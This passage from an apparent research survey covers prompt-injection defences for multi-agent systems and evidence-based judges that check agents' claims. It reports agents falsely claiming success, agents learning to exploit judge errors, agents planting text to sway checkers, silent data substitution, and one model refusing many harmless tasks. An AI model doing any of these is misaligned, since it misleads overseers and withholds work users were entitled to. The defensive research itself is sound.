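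If a CaMeL agent includes text from a document in its instructions to another agent, the other agent's planner will treat that text as part of a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving each handoff two channels, one for instructions and one for values that the receiving planner can't read. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool output. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the two channels.

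### When the plan should depend on the document

CaMeL's planner can write checks for problems it expects. For the patient with kidney disease, it could write a program that uses the reader to check whether the trial excluded such patients and, if so, looks for another drug. But the planner has to choose these checks without seeing the report. If the trial also excluded people who take a common painkiller, an agent reading the report might notice, while the program would continue without checking for this.

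Some requests, such as "follow the repair instructions in this manual", leave the planner with almost nothing to plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks whose steps appear only in untrusted data as a fundamental limitation of these designs.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how much CaMeL reduces task completion on two benchmarks, with no attacks present. AssetOpsBench has 112 usable tasks about industrial equipment, and MultiAgentDojo is their 97-task version of AgentDojo. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with CaMeL running separately in each agent.

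| Model | AssetOpsBench, no CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, no CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 69.1 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 86.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 78.4 | 38.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 55.4 | 76.3 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 13.4 |

Fable 5's MultiAgentDojo scores are low partly because it refused 52 of the harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised a security test. It completed 91.1 per cent of the other 45 without CaMeL and 84.4 per cent with it.

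Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that stronger models tend to lose less performance under CaMeL. This is true on average, but Fable 5 still lost 21 percentage points on AssetOpsBench, about as many as the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two-channel handoff lowered AssetOpsBench scores by a further 3.2 points on average. On MultiAgentDojo, it lowered GPT-5.5's score by another 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by another 15.

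Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. In several AssetOpsBench runs, a subagent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or period instead. The parent agent's program used the substitute without detecting the substitution. Re-grounding is supposed to catch this kind of error, but here the security design made it harder to catch.

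CaMeL's results on the original AgentDojo depend heavily on the model and the set-up. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) quotes earlier results in which CaMeL with OpenAI's o4-mini-high completed between 62.5 and 81.4 per cent of tasks in each of four subject areas. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL completed about half the tasks in three areas but only 1.4 per cent of the travel tasks. In an adapted re-run for *SecureClaw* (2026), it completed 29 of 97 tasks, but none of 629 attacks succeeded. *SecureClaw*'s own system, which lets the agent choose each action after seeing the result of the previous one, completed 59 tasks but did not stop every attack.

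Planning in advance is even harder for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Foerster and colleagues had a planner write programs that check what is on the screen and choose between prepared responses. The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo. Even so, the system kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models that could see the screen as they worked.

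### Access rights and privacy

A document may also be off limits to an agent because it's confidential. A company might use one agent to coordinate work for several customers but not want one customer's data to reach another customer. Zhou and colleagues suggest giving each customer a separate subagent that can open only that customer's files. The coordinating agent can then pass on results without having access to the files behind them.

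CaMeL's planner sends its model provider only the user's request. Willison notes that the reader's task is easier than the planner's, so a smaller model on the user's own computer could do it. Private documents would then never leave that computer, even if the planner runs in the cloud.

Labels can also enforce limits on who may receive information, which matters because summaries often drop such limits. Girrens and Wang give each value a level of confidentiality $c$ and a level of trust $i$. If both levels form simple scales, a value made from two others gets the label

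$$(\max(c_1,c_2),\ \min(i_1,i_2)).$$

The new value takes the highest confidentiality level and the lowest trust level among its inputs. For example, a message that combines a private medical note with text from an unknown website is private, so the system would not post it publicly. It is also untrusted, so the system would not use it to choose who receives a payment.

Labeling the data alone does not always prevent leaks. Suppose a program reads a private test result and sends one of two standard messages depending on the result. Neither message contains private data, but the recipient can work out the result from which one arrives. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that labels can miss this leak if they track data but not the program's branches, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter misses some of these cases. Girrens and Wang's system applies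 the test result's label to everything the program does because of that result.

### Letting a restricted agent read

The security argument is against letting one agent both read untrusted text and act freely, so an agent can still read the source if the system limits what that agent can do or return. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a system that looks for invoices by giving each file to a separate reader without tools. Each reader can answer only yes or no, so at worst a malicious file is mistaken for an invoice. An acting agent could safely receive the answer to "Did the trial exclude patients with kidney disease?" in the same way, although the answer might be wrong.

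Quotations are harder to make safe. Word-for-word extracts improved the citations in Hirsch and colleagues' research system, but an extract can contain the planted text. The system can pass the extract by reference to the user's screen, or to a writer that has no powerful tools. An agent with such tools that reads the extract faces the same risk as if it had opened the document.

Zhou and colleagues built a less restrictive system. Its subagents keep their tools after reading an untrusted document but have only the privileges of the document's source. On AgentDojo's 21 tasks in the chat program Slack, the system completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL when both enforced their security rules.

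They also simulated the worst case by forcing subagents to obey planted instructions. With the rules in force, the system resisted all 735 attacks with each of four models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. Without them, it resisted 425 to 621, depending on the model. But the rules also blocked a lot of legitimate work. Under attack, the system completed 294 to 351 tasks with the rules, compared with 494 to 558 without them.

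Girrens and Wang found a similar trade-off. On the original AgentDojo tasks, enforcing labels reduced successful attacks from four in 949 to none, but also cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent. Many ordinary jobs require an agent to act on outside information, such as paying the amount on an invoice, and a strict rule blocks these along with attacks. A system can ask the user to approve such actions, but Willison worries that people who see too many requests will start approving everything.

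How much of this protection an agent needs depends on what it can do. The agent in the drug example only drafts treatment plans. If a doctor reviews each draft and the agent has no other tools, it can read the whole trial report, and the main risk is a misleading draft. An agent that can order the drug itself should receive the patient's details and the approved prescription as labelled values, and a separate agent that can't place orders should read the report.

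## Sauron, a verifier that checks each claim at its source

An agent that only judges another agent's work can read untrusted documents fairly safely, but it can also skip them and believe the other agent's report of success. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge called Sauron that can base a verdict on a claim only after a separate step has checked the claim against its source.

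Sauron works from a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria for a piece of work. Developers use rubric verdicts to compare agents and to reward them in training, so a judge that accepts false reports could train an agent to write more of them.

### Judges that rely on the agent's account

Agents often report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined customer-service tasks that eight models had failed. The agent told the customer it had done something it hadn't in 45 per cent of the failed airline tasks and 47 per cent of the failed retail tasks. It did so in only 3 per cent of the failed telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the result.

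Advani then gave the full transcripts to five judge models. None scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished.

Those judge models are old, and an agent's report doesn't always mislead a judge. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) randomly varied whether judges of coding work saw the agent's final message, and found that seeing it did not make them accept more failed work. The judges could also see the code changes, so they may have relied less on the agent's description.

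Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested how hiding part of the record affects judges' verdicts. In cases that judges got right from the full record, they replaced a subagent's steps with only its returned result. The judge then gave a wrong verdict or no usable one in 31 per cent of these cases. Across this and two other ways of hiding steps, restoring the missing steps recovered 85.5 per cent of the lost verdicts.

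Some of that loss comes from judges answering inconsistently. In a smaller test with two models, asking again without restoring anything recovered 23 to 33 per cent of the lost verdicts, while restoring the exact steps recovered 74 to 83 per cent. The 31 per cent also overstates the number of wrong verdicts, because many judges declined to answer when they lacked evidence, which is better than guessing.

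### From a claim to a verdict

In Sanayei and colleagues' main example, a user asks a personal assistant to track February's spending and update a report about saving for a house. The assistant replies that it has updated the report. Its record contains 51 events, and the rubric has 30 criteria, including these:

| Criterion | What Sauron finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The stored house-fund goal is $20,000 | The saved data contains $20,000 | Met |
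| The saved Amazon total matches the account data | The report has $1,147, but the account data in the record has $1,832.48 | Unmet |
| The assistant consulted the Chase account before reporting the total | The account lookup comes before the report in the record | Met |

A small model first groups criteria that probably need the same evidence and writes a short guide to the record. An investigator then handles each group, and can use the guide to direct its search but not as evidence. The Amazon and Chase criteria depend on the same account lookup, so the investigator needs to find it only once.

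As in recursive language models, the material stays outside the investigator's context. The investigator uses broad queries to find where something is and narrow ones to read it. Each response is limited to 24,000 characters. By default, an investigator with three criteria can take up to 42 turns and use about 700,000 tokens, including those used to check its claims.

When the investigator finds something relevant, it submits what Sanayei and colleagues call an evidence atom,

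$$a = (x, t, \ell),$$

which consists of a claim, an evidence type and a locator. For the savings goal, the claim is that the stored goal is $20,000, the type is `state_value_match` and the locator is `budget.house_fund.goal`.

A separate evidence verifier uses the locator to fetch the source itself, and the evidence type determines how the claim is checked. For an exact claim, such as the savings goal, ordinary code compares the claim with the stored value. A claim that needs interpretation goes to a faithfulness checker, a separate model call. An example is the claim that the report attributes February's overspending to one-off Amazon purchases. The checker receives only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's reasoning can't influence it.

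If the investigator claims that the assistant emailed the report but the verifier can't retrieve the cited source, the verifier rejects the claim. The verifier returns every rejected claim with a reason, and the investigator can revise the claim or look again.

The investigator then proposes a verdict, and a further step accepts it only if verified claims support it. For the Amazon criterion, both totals are quoted correctly and they differ, so the verdict is "unmet". Each verdict includes a receipt that lists the claims and their locators, so a person can check the evidence without repeating the search. If the budget runs out first, the verdict defaults to "unmet", with a marker showing that evidence was missing.

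Sauron can still reach a wrong verdict if its search is incomplete, even if every claim is true, but it has partial safeguards against this. To verify that the assistant never used a particular tool, code checks every recorded tool call, because a search that returns nothing may have missed part of the record. For criteria containing words like "all" or "none", another model call checks whether the evidence covers every case. By default, this check runs only in groups of eight or more criteria.

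*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the roles further, using different agents to propose each check, run it and review the result. The agent that works out what the task requires never sees the working agent's account, so the account can't lower the standard. The system picked a good attempt on 30 of 36 command-line tasks that had both good and bad attempts. A judge that used the same model to score transcripts did so on 24. But the work took about ten times as long when the system ran alongside a working agent.

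### Results on personal-assistant tasks

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 tasks carried out by an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. People had labelled 2,586 criteria, about 30 per cent of them as unmet. The main measure is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of unmet criteria that the judge correctly flags, $FP$ the number of met criteria that it wrongly flags, and $FN$ the number of unmet criteria that it misses. These are the results with GPT-5.6 Sol:

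| Judge | What it can inspect besides the final reply | F1 | Wrong verdicts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Record and final state | 0.96 | 65 | $298 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | 121 | $388 |
| Archipelago | Changes to the final state | 0.92 | 124 | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | Nothing | 0.65 | 688 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Record and final state | 0.52 | 1,204 | $235 |

Sauron made just over half as many errors as Gandalf, the strongest baseline, and cost 23 per cent less, at about 11.5 cents per criterion compared with Gandalf's 15 cents. It also had the highest F1 with each of the other seven models, although with Claude Sonnet 5 its lead over Gandalf was only 0.01.

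Autorubric scored low partly because it was given so little information. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), who built Gandalf, gave Autorubric the agent's full record on a different set of personal tasks. It scored 0.934, close to Gandalf's 0.955.

Dücker and colleagues also found that Gandalf's cost depends heavily on how many criteria it handles per session. On a set of banking tasks, the cost ranged from about $10 to $72, while F1 stayed between 0.858 and 0.880. Sauron's 23 per cent saving might therefore shrink or disappear with different settings. The two teams work for different companies, Scale AI and Handshake AI, and each found its own judge best in its own tests.

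Sauron's lead over Gandalf was larger on criteria about how the agent did the work (0.97 against 0.90) than on criteria about the result (0.96 against 0.93). Gandalf still did well on the criteria about how the work was done, without seeing the record. Some actions leave evidence in the final state, and the agent's final reply is sometimes a good guide to what happened, though not when it is false.

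### When the report and the facts disagree

To test this, Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in other recorded tasks. Each of 637 pairs contains a faulty version and a clean one. In one type of pair, a tool reports saving a value, but the researchers have removed that value from the final state. Other types include a claim of an action that never took place and a tool call moved to after the final reply. This time they also gave Gandalf and Autorubric the full record:

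| Judge | Faults detected | False alarms | Difference | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | 0.95 | $0.21 |
| Autorubric with the record | 84% | 13% | 0.71 | $0.26 |
| Gandalf with the record | 74% | 7% | 0.67 | $0.99 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% | 0.36 | $0.07 |
| Gandalf without the record | 52% | 43% | 0.09 | $0.67 |

Gandalf is the best evidence that access to the sources isn't enough on its own. Like Sauron, it could open both the record and the final state, but it still missed about a quarter of the faults. When the saved value was missing, it scored −0.10, slightly worse than guessing, while Sauron scored a perfect 1.00. Gandalf apparently didn't compare the two sources reliably.

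Autorubric, by contrast, had no way to inspect the final state. It scored −0.94 on faults where a value in the state contradicted the agent's account. A judge that always gave the same answer would score zero on these faults, so the low score probably comes from declining to answer, which the scoring counts as an error on both versions. Without the two types of fault that depend on comparing the state with the record, the published averages imply scores of about 0.95 for Sauron, 0.94 for Autorubric and 0.83 for Gandalf. When the record contained all the necessary evidence, giving it to a capable model worked almost as well as Sauron's whole procedure.

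The final state often exposes a false report. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes an agent that recorded three clips when the user had asked for one video, then claimed to have finished. Two other judges accepted the work, but the paper's verifier found the extra clips in the app's media store.

### What each part is worth

Sanayei and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of Sauron one at a time and tested each version on a mixture of 860 cases from the two tests above. The full system scored 0.96 on this mixture.

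| Change | Effect on F1 | Cost relative to the full system |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the record | −0.15 | 1.00 |
| Whole record placed in context | +0.01 | 3.03 |
| No guide to the record | 0.00 | 1.15 |
| No claim checks | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| No faithfulness checker, but mechanical checks kept | −0.03 | 0.66 |
| All claims sent to the faithfulness checker | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| A separate session for each criterion | −0.01 | 1.63 |

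Access to the record matters most, but its value in ordinary grading is probably less than 0.15, because about 40 per cent of the cases came from the planted-fault test, where the evidence is often only in the record.

Putting the whole record into context slightly improved accuracy, so on these tasks the short queries mainly save money. The records are not very long, with a median of 53 events in the main test. In the ledger experiment, a much weaker model became far less accurate as its history grew, and the same might happen to a judge whose agent has worked for days.

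Claim checks prevent some errors but account for 40 per cent of the cost. Nearly all of their benefit comes from the faithfulness checker. Exact claims were rare in these cases, and the model could check them as reliably as code could.

At the main test's prices, the checks cost about 4.6 cents per criterion. If dropping them reduced F1 from 0.96 to 0.93 in that test too, wrong verdicts would rise from about 25 to 43 per 1,000 criteria, so the checks would cost roughly $2.50 for each wrong verdict they prevented. That is cheap if the verdict decides whether a company accepts a day's work or releases a payment. It may be too much for a rough comparison of two agents across thousands of criteria, where random errors tend to even out.

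Errors don't average out if they consistently favour an agent that writes convincing reports. Training makes this worse because the agent can learn to produce whatever its judge wrongly rewards. An average F1 doesn't show how easily an agent could exploit the remaining errors, so a developer using the verdicts as rewards has more reason to check claims at their sources.

Using a cheaper model is a better way to save money than removing the claim checks. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the full system scored 0.94 on the main test for $64. Sol without claim checks would score about 0.93 and cost about $179, if the effects in the table carry over. With the even cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, Sauron scored 0.91 for $7.80, nearly matching Gandalf with Sol at a fiftieth of the cost.

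Finding evidence can cost much more than judging it. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) estimates that checking one academic citation costs about 1.1 cents, including 1 cent to find the relevant passage. That system gives a model the full text of each cited article. Much of this cost could be avoided if the upstream agent gave the passage's exact location, but a checker that reads only that passage will miss any caveat elsewhere in the article.

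### Ruling out an error takes more reading

The savings disappeared on *TRAIL* (2025), a benchmark of 148 recorded agent runs in which people had marked 841 errors. Sauron had to decide which of 21 categories of error each run contained and locate the errors it found. It had only the records, not the final states.

| Judge and model | Research runs, error types (F1) | Research runs, errors located | Coding runs, error types (F1) | Coding runs, errors located | Cost |
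|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron, Sol | 0.53 | 73% | 0.68 | 43% | $841 |
| Gandalf, Sol | 0.46 | 53% | 0.61 | 24% | $441 |
| TRAIL's own judge, Sol | 0.46 | 55% | 0.47 | 21% | $405 |
| Sauron, Terra | 0.51 | 77% | 0.68 | 57% | $202 |

With the same model, Sauron cost two to three times as much as the other judges. They processed each record in one or two model calls, while Sauron sent several investigators through the same material. Short queries save little when nearly all of the material is relevant. For example, one passage can prove that an agent misused a tool, but a judge may have to read every step to rule out misuse.

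Even when it ran on Terra, a cheaper model, Sauron beat both of the other judges running on Sol on every measure, at about half their cost.

Even Sauron was far from reliable. With Sol, it found both the location and the correct type for 44 per cent of the marked errors in research runs, but only 10 per cent in coding runs. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), the coding records are much longer and contain more tool calls. The location scores may also overstate Sauron's accuracy, because they measure how many marked errors a judge finds but don't penalise it for flagging locations where there was no error.

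### Disagreements about what a criterion means

Both tests with access to the final state used recordings of a single agent doing personal-assistant work in English. *TRAIL* covers other agents and kinds of work but doesn't give access to the final state, so it can't show how well Sauron compares a record with that state in other settings.

Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 cases in the main test where Sauron's verdict differed from the human label. In all but three, the disagreement was about how to interpret the criterion, not what the evidence showed. In 48 of the 65, Sauron applied the criterion more strictly than the annotators did. For example, one criterion required the report to give the next Amazon Prime billing date as May 22, 2026. The report gave "next billing May 22", which the annotators accepted and Sauron rejected because the year was missing.

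Clearer criteria might settle these disagreements, but more access to the source would not. The two annotators disagreed with each other on about 5 per cent of the criteria before a senior colleague decided, while Sauron disagreed with the final labels on 2.5 per cent. When disagreement is this low, a higher score may partly reflect a closer match to how the annotators tend to read the criteria. Sun, Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in their verifier, which made two of its six misses because it read the task too literally.

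A more serious uncertainty is how well Sauron would work against an agent that tries to deceive it. The working agent writes some of the text that the faithfulness checker reads, so it could include passages meant to influence the checker. The planted faults imitate some kinds of cheating, but Sanayei and colleagues have not yet trained an agent on Sauron's verdicts to see whether it learns to exploit them.

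## Checking only the claims a decision depends on

Sauron's claim checks cost about five cents per criterion, but checking costs much more when the checker has to search for the evidence. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) put the cost of automatically checking a claim against the wider scientific literature at $1.16. A human expert can need hours to check one claim, and a research report may contain hundreds of claims. Readers therefore often check only a few, so they need to know which to choose and how far to trust the rest.

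### What a reader learns from five random checks

In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) worked out what a reader can conclude when a text passes a partial check. The reader picks $b$ of the text's $n$ claims at random, compares each with its source, and passes the text if all $b$ hold up. A sound text has no false or unsupported claims, while a flawed one has $f$.

There are $\binom{n}{b}$ ways to pick $b$ claims from $n$, all equally likely. A flawed text passes only if every pick comes from its $n-f$ good claims, which can happen in $\binom{n-f}{b}$ ways. The chance that a flawed text passes is therefore

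$$q = \frac{\binom{n-f}{b}}{\binom{n}{b}}.$$

Suppose a brief has 40 claims, two of them false, and the reader checks five at random. There is a 76% chance that the reader checks neither false claim and the brief passes.

What the reader wants to know is how likely a brief is to be sound once it has passed. Bańka and Chudziak call this the predictive value of a pass. If $p$ is the probability that the brief was sound before the check, Bayes' rule gives

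$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}.$$

With $p = 0.5$, this is about 0.57, so five successful checks raise the reader's confidence from 50 to 57 per cent. Of 1,000 such briefs, all 500 sound ones pass, and so do about 381 of the 500 flawed ones.

That may still be enough if mistakes do little harm. If using a sound brief gains $V$ and using a flawed one loses $L$, the reader should use the brief only when the predictive value is at least $L/(V+L)$. At a predictive value of 0.57, the loss can be at most 1.3 times the gain.

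The same five checks are worth less as the text gets longer. Bańka and Chudziak built texts from claims in FEVEROUS, a dataset in which people have labelled claims according to whether text and tables support them. Each flawed text had two bad claims, and the simulated reader always checked five:

| | 10 claims | 80 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims checked | 50% | 6.25% |
| Flawed texts that passed | 22.0% | 88.0% |
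| All texts that passed | 61.0% | 94.0% |
| Sound texts among those that passed | 82.0% | 53.2% |

The longer texts passed far more often, but a pass was only slightly better than a coin toss. An agent could therefore make its report more likely to pass by padding it with facts that are easy to confirm. The simulations used the dataset's labels as a perfect checker, so they mainly confirm the arithmetic and don't measure how well real checking works.

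To keep the predictive value at 0.8 when two claims are bad, the reader must check 5 claims out of 10, 20 out of 40, or 40 out of 80. For 0.9, the reader must check 7, 27 or 53. In long texts, $q$ is roughly $e^{-bf/n}$, so the number of checks must grow in proportion to the length.

Random checks work better when errors are common. When a fifth of the claims in each flawed text were bad, the predictive value of five checks fell only from 0.82 for texts with 10 claims to 0.76 for texts with 80. A reader can use random checks to catch a generally careless writer, but is likely to miss one or two isolated mistakes in an otherwise accurate report.

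### Claims that would change the action

The formula gives every claim equal weight, but a reader making a decision usually cares much more about a few of them. Suppose the 40-claim brief recommends the blood-pressure drug for a patient. The recommendation might rest on four claims: that the drug works, that the trial result applies to someone with his kidney function, that the drug is safe with his other medicines, and that the dose is right. The other 36 cover matters such as where the trial took place and when regulators approved the drug.

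The recommendation would change if any of the first four claims were false. A random sample of five claims would miss all four 57 per cent of the time and include all four about once in 18,000 tries. Checking just those four takes one fewer check than checking the sample. However, it leaves the other 36 claims unverified, which matters if someone later reuses the brief for a different decision.

Whether a claim is worth checking therefore depends on the action as well as the claim. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that stored a customer's address sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably post some printed documents to that address without checking it, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. They call a stored fact critical if an error in it would materially change the loss from the action. An ordinary memory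 search also returns the many facts that are relevant to a task but not critical.

A check is useless if the agent will act the same way whatever it finds. For example, looking up a recipient's current address doesn't help a parcel arrive if the agent ships it to the old address anyway.

Suppose the address has a 10 per cent chance of being out of date, a parcel sent to the wrong place is a total loss, and declining to ship costs $20. A check costs $1 and gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time. Under Wang and colleagues' model, the best choice depends on the parcel's value:

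| Value of the parcel | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Under $40 | Ship without checking |
| $40 to $3,240 | Check first |
| Over $3,240 | Decline without checking |

In the last row, the check can't change the decision. Even after a reassuring check, the address has a 0.6 per cent chance of being wrong. For a $4,000 parcel, that is an expected loss of about $23, which is more than the cost of declining. A perfect check would be worth doing however valuable the parcel was.

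### A simple rule for choosing checks

A rougher rule covers many ordinary cases. It is an illustration, not a finding from any study. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is false, $d$ the chance that discovering this would change the decision, $L$ the loss that the change would avoid, and $c$ the cost of checking. The claim is worth checking when

$$p \times d \times L > c.$$

For the drug brief, suppose that each claim has a 5 per cent chance of being false, that a wrong recommendation costs $5,000, and that a check costs $1. Here $d$ is the chance that the recommendation is wrong if the claim is false. For the four claims the recommendation depends on, $d$ is 1, so checking each one is worth $250. If $d$ is one in a thousand for the others, checking one of them is worth 25 cents, which is less than the check costs, so it isn't worth doing.

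At five cents per check, though, it would be worth checking all 40 claims, for a total of $2. Choosing which claims to check saves money mainly when the evidence is hard to find or an expert has to judge it.

The larger risk is failing to recognise a load-bearing claim. If errors are independent and checks are perfect, these are the chances that the recommendation still rests on at least one false claim:

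| Claims checked | Cost | Chance of a remaining false load-bearing claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 18.5% |
| Five at random | $5 | 16.4% |
| Three of the four load-bearing claims | $3 | 5.0% |
| All four | $4 | 0% |

Three well-chosen checks are far better than five random ones. But missing the fourth claim saves $1 and leaves an expected loss of $250. The reader gets no warning, because none of the three checks found an error. Checking two of the remaining 37 claims at random would include the missed one only about 5 per cent of the time.

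In this example, the claim about kidney function is the easiest to miss because the brief may not state it. The brief might read "Lowers blood pressure in adults," and the reader may assume that this includes the patient. Ranking the brief's sentences by importance won't reveal an unstated assumption. A safer method is to start from the action, list what would have to be true for it to be right, and look for each item in the sources.

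### A test with stored memories

Wang and colleagues' system, AMV-Guard, works roughly this way. When an agent proposes an action, a language model lists the facts the action depends on. A separate set of rules adds the inputs and preconditions the tool requires. The system then estimates how likely each fact is to be wrong and chooses checks that could change the decision, reconsidering after each result.

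Wang and colleagues tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment in which agents use tools such as contacts and messaging. They changed the environment after the agent had stored its memories, so that some were out of date.

| Policy | Average cost of checks | Cases in which a harmful action went ahead | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 66.7% | 68.2% |
| Check everything | 1.98 | 23.7% | 74.6% |
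| Fixed policy with the same information as AMV-Guard | 1.84 | 0% | 72.3% |
| AMV-Guard | 1.22 | 0% | 73.9% |

AMV-Guard spent 33.9 per cent less on checks than the fixed policy. Checking everything cost more and still let harmful actions through, probably because some facts had no reliable check. AMV-Guard was also more cautious, allowing an action in 44 per cent of cases, compared with 63 per cent for the policy that checked everything. The harm figures cover only harm that Wang and colleagues' system was responsible for. When harm from the agent's own planning mistakes is included, 7 per cent of runs with AMV-Guard ended in harm.

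In AppWorld, a second simulated environment, the method cut checking costs by 21.3 per cent compared with the fixed policy. But agents completed 28.0 per cent of tasks with it and 35.5 per cent with no checks. Each action had only one combined condition to verify, so this test doesn't show how well the method picks out critical facts.

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues gave the system unfamiliar tools, unfamiliar subject areas or loosely worded text. It identified between 92 and 96 per cent of critical facts, and harmful actions went ahead in 8 to 15 per cent of cases. If a decision depends on four facts and the system recognises each one independently at these identification rates, it will miss at least one in 15 to 27 per cent of decisions. Later steps can't recover a fact that the system never listed, though they can discard one that doesn't matter.

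These experiments used stored memories, such as a contact's details, not summaries of long documents. There appears to be no direct test of agents picking out the important claims in another agent's summary. Researchers could run one by planting errors in long summaries, having agents check only the claims their decisions depend on, and comparing those decisions with the ones agents make after checking random claims and after checking every claim.

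### Choosing claims by importance or uncertainty

The closest research on written text ranks claims by how much they matter to a question or a report, rather than to an action. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label the claims in an answer as vital, okay or less important. They used 6,733 questions, each with an ordinary answer, a version with the key fact changed and a version with it deleted. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the changed answer begins by calling him a Sioux leader.

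For questions with a single right answer, changing the key fact lowered the share of supported claims from 82.6 to 76.6 per cent overall, and from 72.8 to 48.7 per cent among claims labelled vital, so the labels helped expose the error. They helped much less with open-ended requests such as a short biography, where it is unclear which facts matter most. A checker that knows the specific decision may have an easier job than one that knows only the general topic.

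*MAD-Fact* (2025) measures a fact's importance by asking several strong models the same question and counting how many mention that fact. This could undervalue an unusual caveat. If only one trial report explains that patients with kidney disease clear a drug slowly, few models are likely to mention it.

Other methods focus on claims a model is uncertain about. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vinod, 2026) describes a system that searches the web only when a model is uncertain whether the supplied passage supports a fact, which happened for a minority of facts. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) also has the model argue from opposing assumptions. If the model is uncertain of its verdict and its arguments contradict each other, the system runs its deepest search.

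In the simple rule, uncertainty is an estimate of $p$, while importance is closer to $d \times L$. A system that uses only uncertainty may use its budget to check uncertain but unimportant claims and accept a confident mistake about something vital. Confidence can also be a poor guide to $p$. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.32 before recalibration and 0.08 after.

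When Huang and colleagues selected claims for experts to check, they sampled more heavily from claims that were central to a report's thesis and from claims that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. They did this to direct the experts' time and didn't compare it with random sampling, so it isn't evidence that this selection works better.

Their experiment does show that choosing the right claim to check is not enough, because even experts can misjudge it. They hid claims with known answers among those they gave to PhD-level specialists, and most of the hidden claims contained deliberate errors. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8 per cent of the hidden claims correctly. After three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from automatic checkers, they judged 90.9 per cent correctly. Bańka and Chudziak's formula assumes that every check is correct, so a pass from an unaided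 expert could be worth even less than the formula suggests.

Checking only the claims that have citations could miss some that support the recommendation. *DEER* (2025) found that 37.5 per cent of the verifiable claims in a set of research reports had no explicit citation.

### Tracing an unsupported claim to its origin

If a check shows that a claim the decision depends on is wrong, correcting the final text may not be enough, because other agents may be using the same faulty summary. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a method that traces a claim back through the intermediate texts. The method requires a copy of each text and a record of which texts the system used to produce it.

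Suppose the treatment plan says that the drug lowers blood pressure in adults. VeriTrail would start with the text that the planning agent received and work backwards:

| Text | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|
| Second agent's note, "Lowers blood pressure in adults" | Yes |
| First agent's summary, which specifies normal kidney function | Not fully |
| Trial report | Not fully |

The second agent's note is the earliest text that supports the claim, so the error probably entered there. A developer could correct the note and look more closely at anything else that came from it.

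At each step, a language model selects relevant sentences by number, and software discards any number that doesn't match a sentence, so the trail can't contain invented quotations. The search ends after a set number of consecutive failures to find full support.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested the method on 734 claims from summaries of books and 560 claims from answers based on 1,479 news articles. These are the results with GPT-4o, alongside a simpler method that retrieved the 15 passages most similar to the claim:

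| Method | Books, unsupported claims found | Books, correct alarms | News, unsupported claims found | News, correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stop after one failure | 86.5% | 44.1% | 89.8% | 55.1% |
| VeriTrail, stop after three failures | 70.8% | 75.6% | 55.9% | 84.5% |
| Retrieve 15 passages | 69.8% | 39.6% | 57.5% | 66.4% |

Stopping after one failure catches more errors but raises more false alarms, because the model may have overlooked a supporting sentence. It is probably the better setting for the few claims a decision depends on, where a false alarm only means a second look. This setting cost $0.90 per claim for books and $1.22 for news with GPT-4o, but only 9 to 14 cents with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

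Tracing itself did not consistently improve detection. When Metropolitansky and Larson kept the tracing but replaced the model's choice of sentences with ordinary retrieval, the method did worse than retrieval alone on books, though better on news. Tracing is mainly useful for suggesting where to make the repair.

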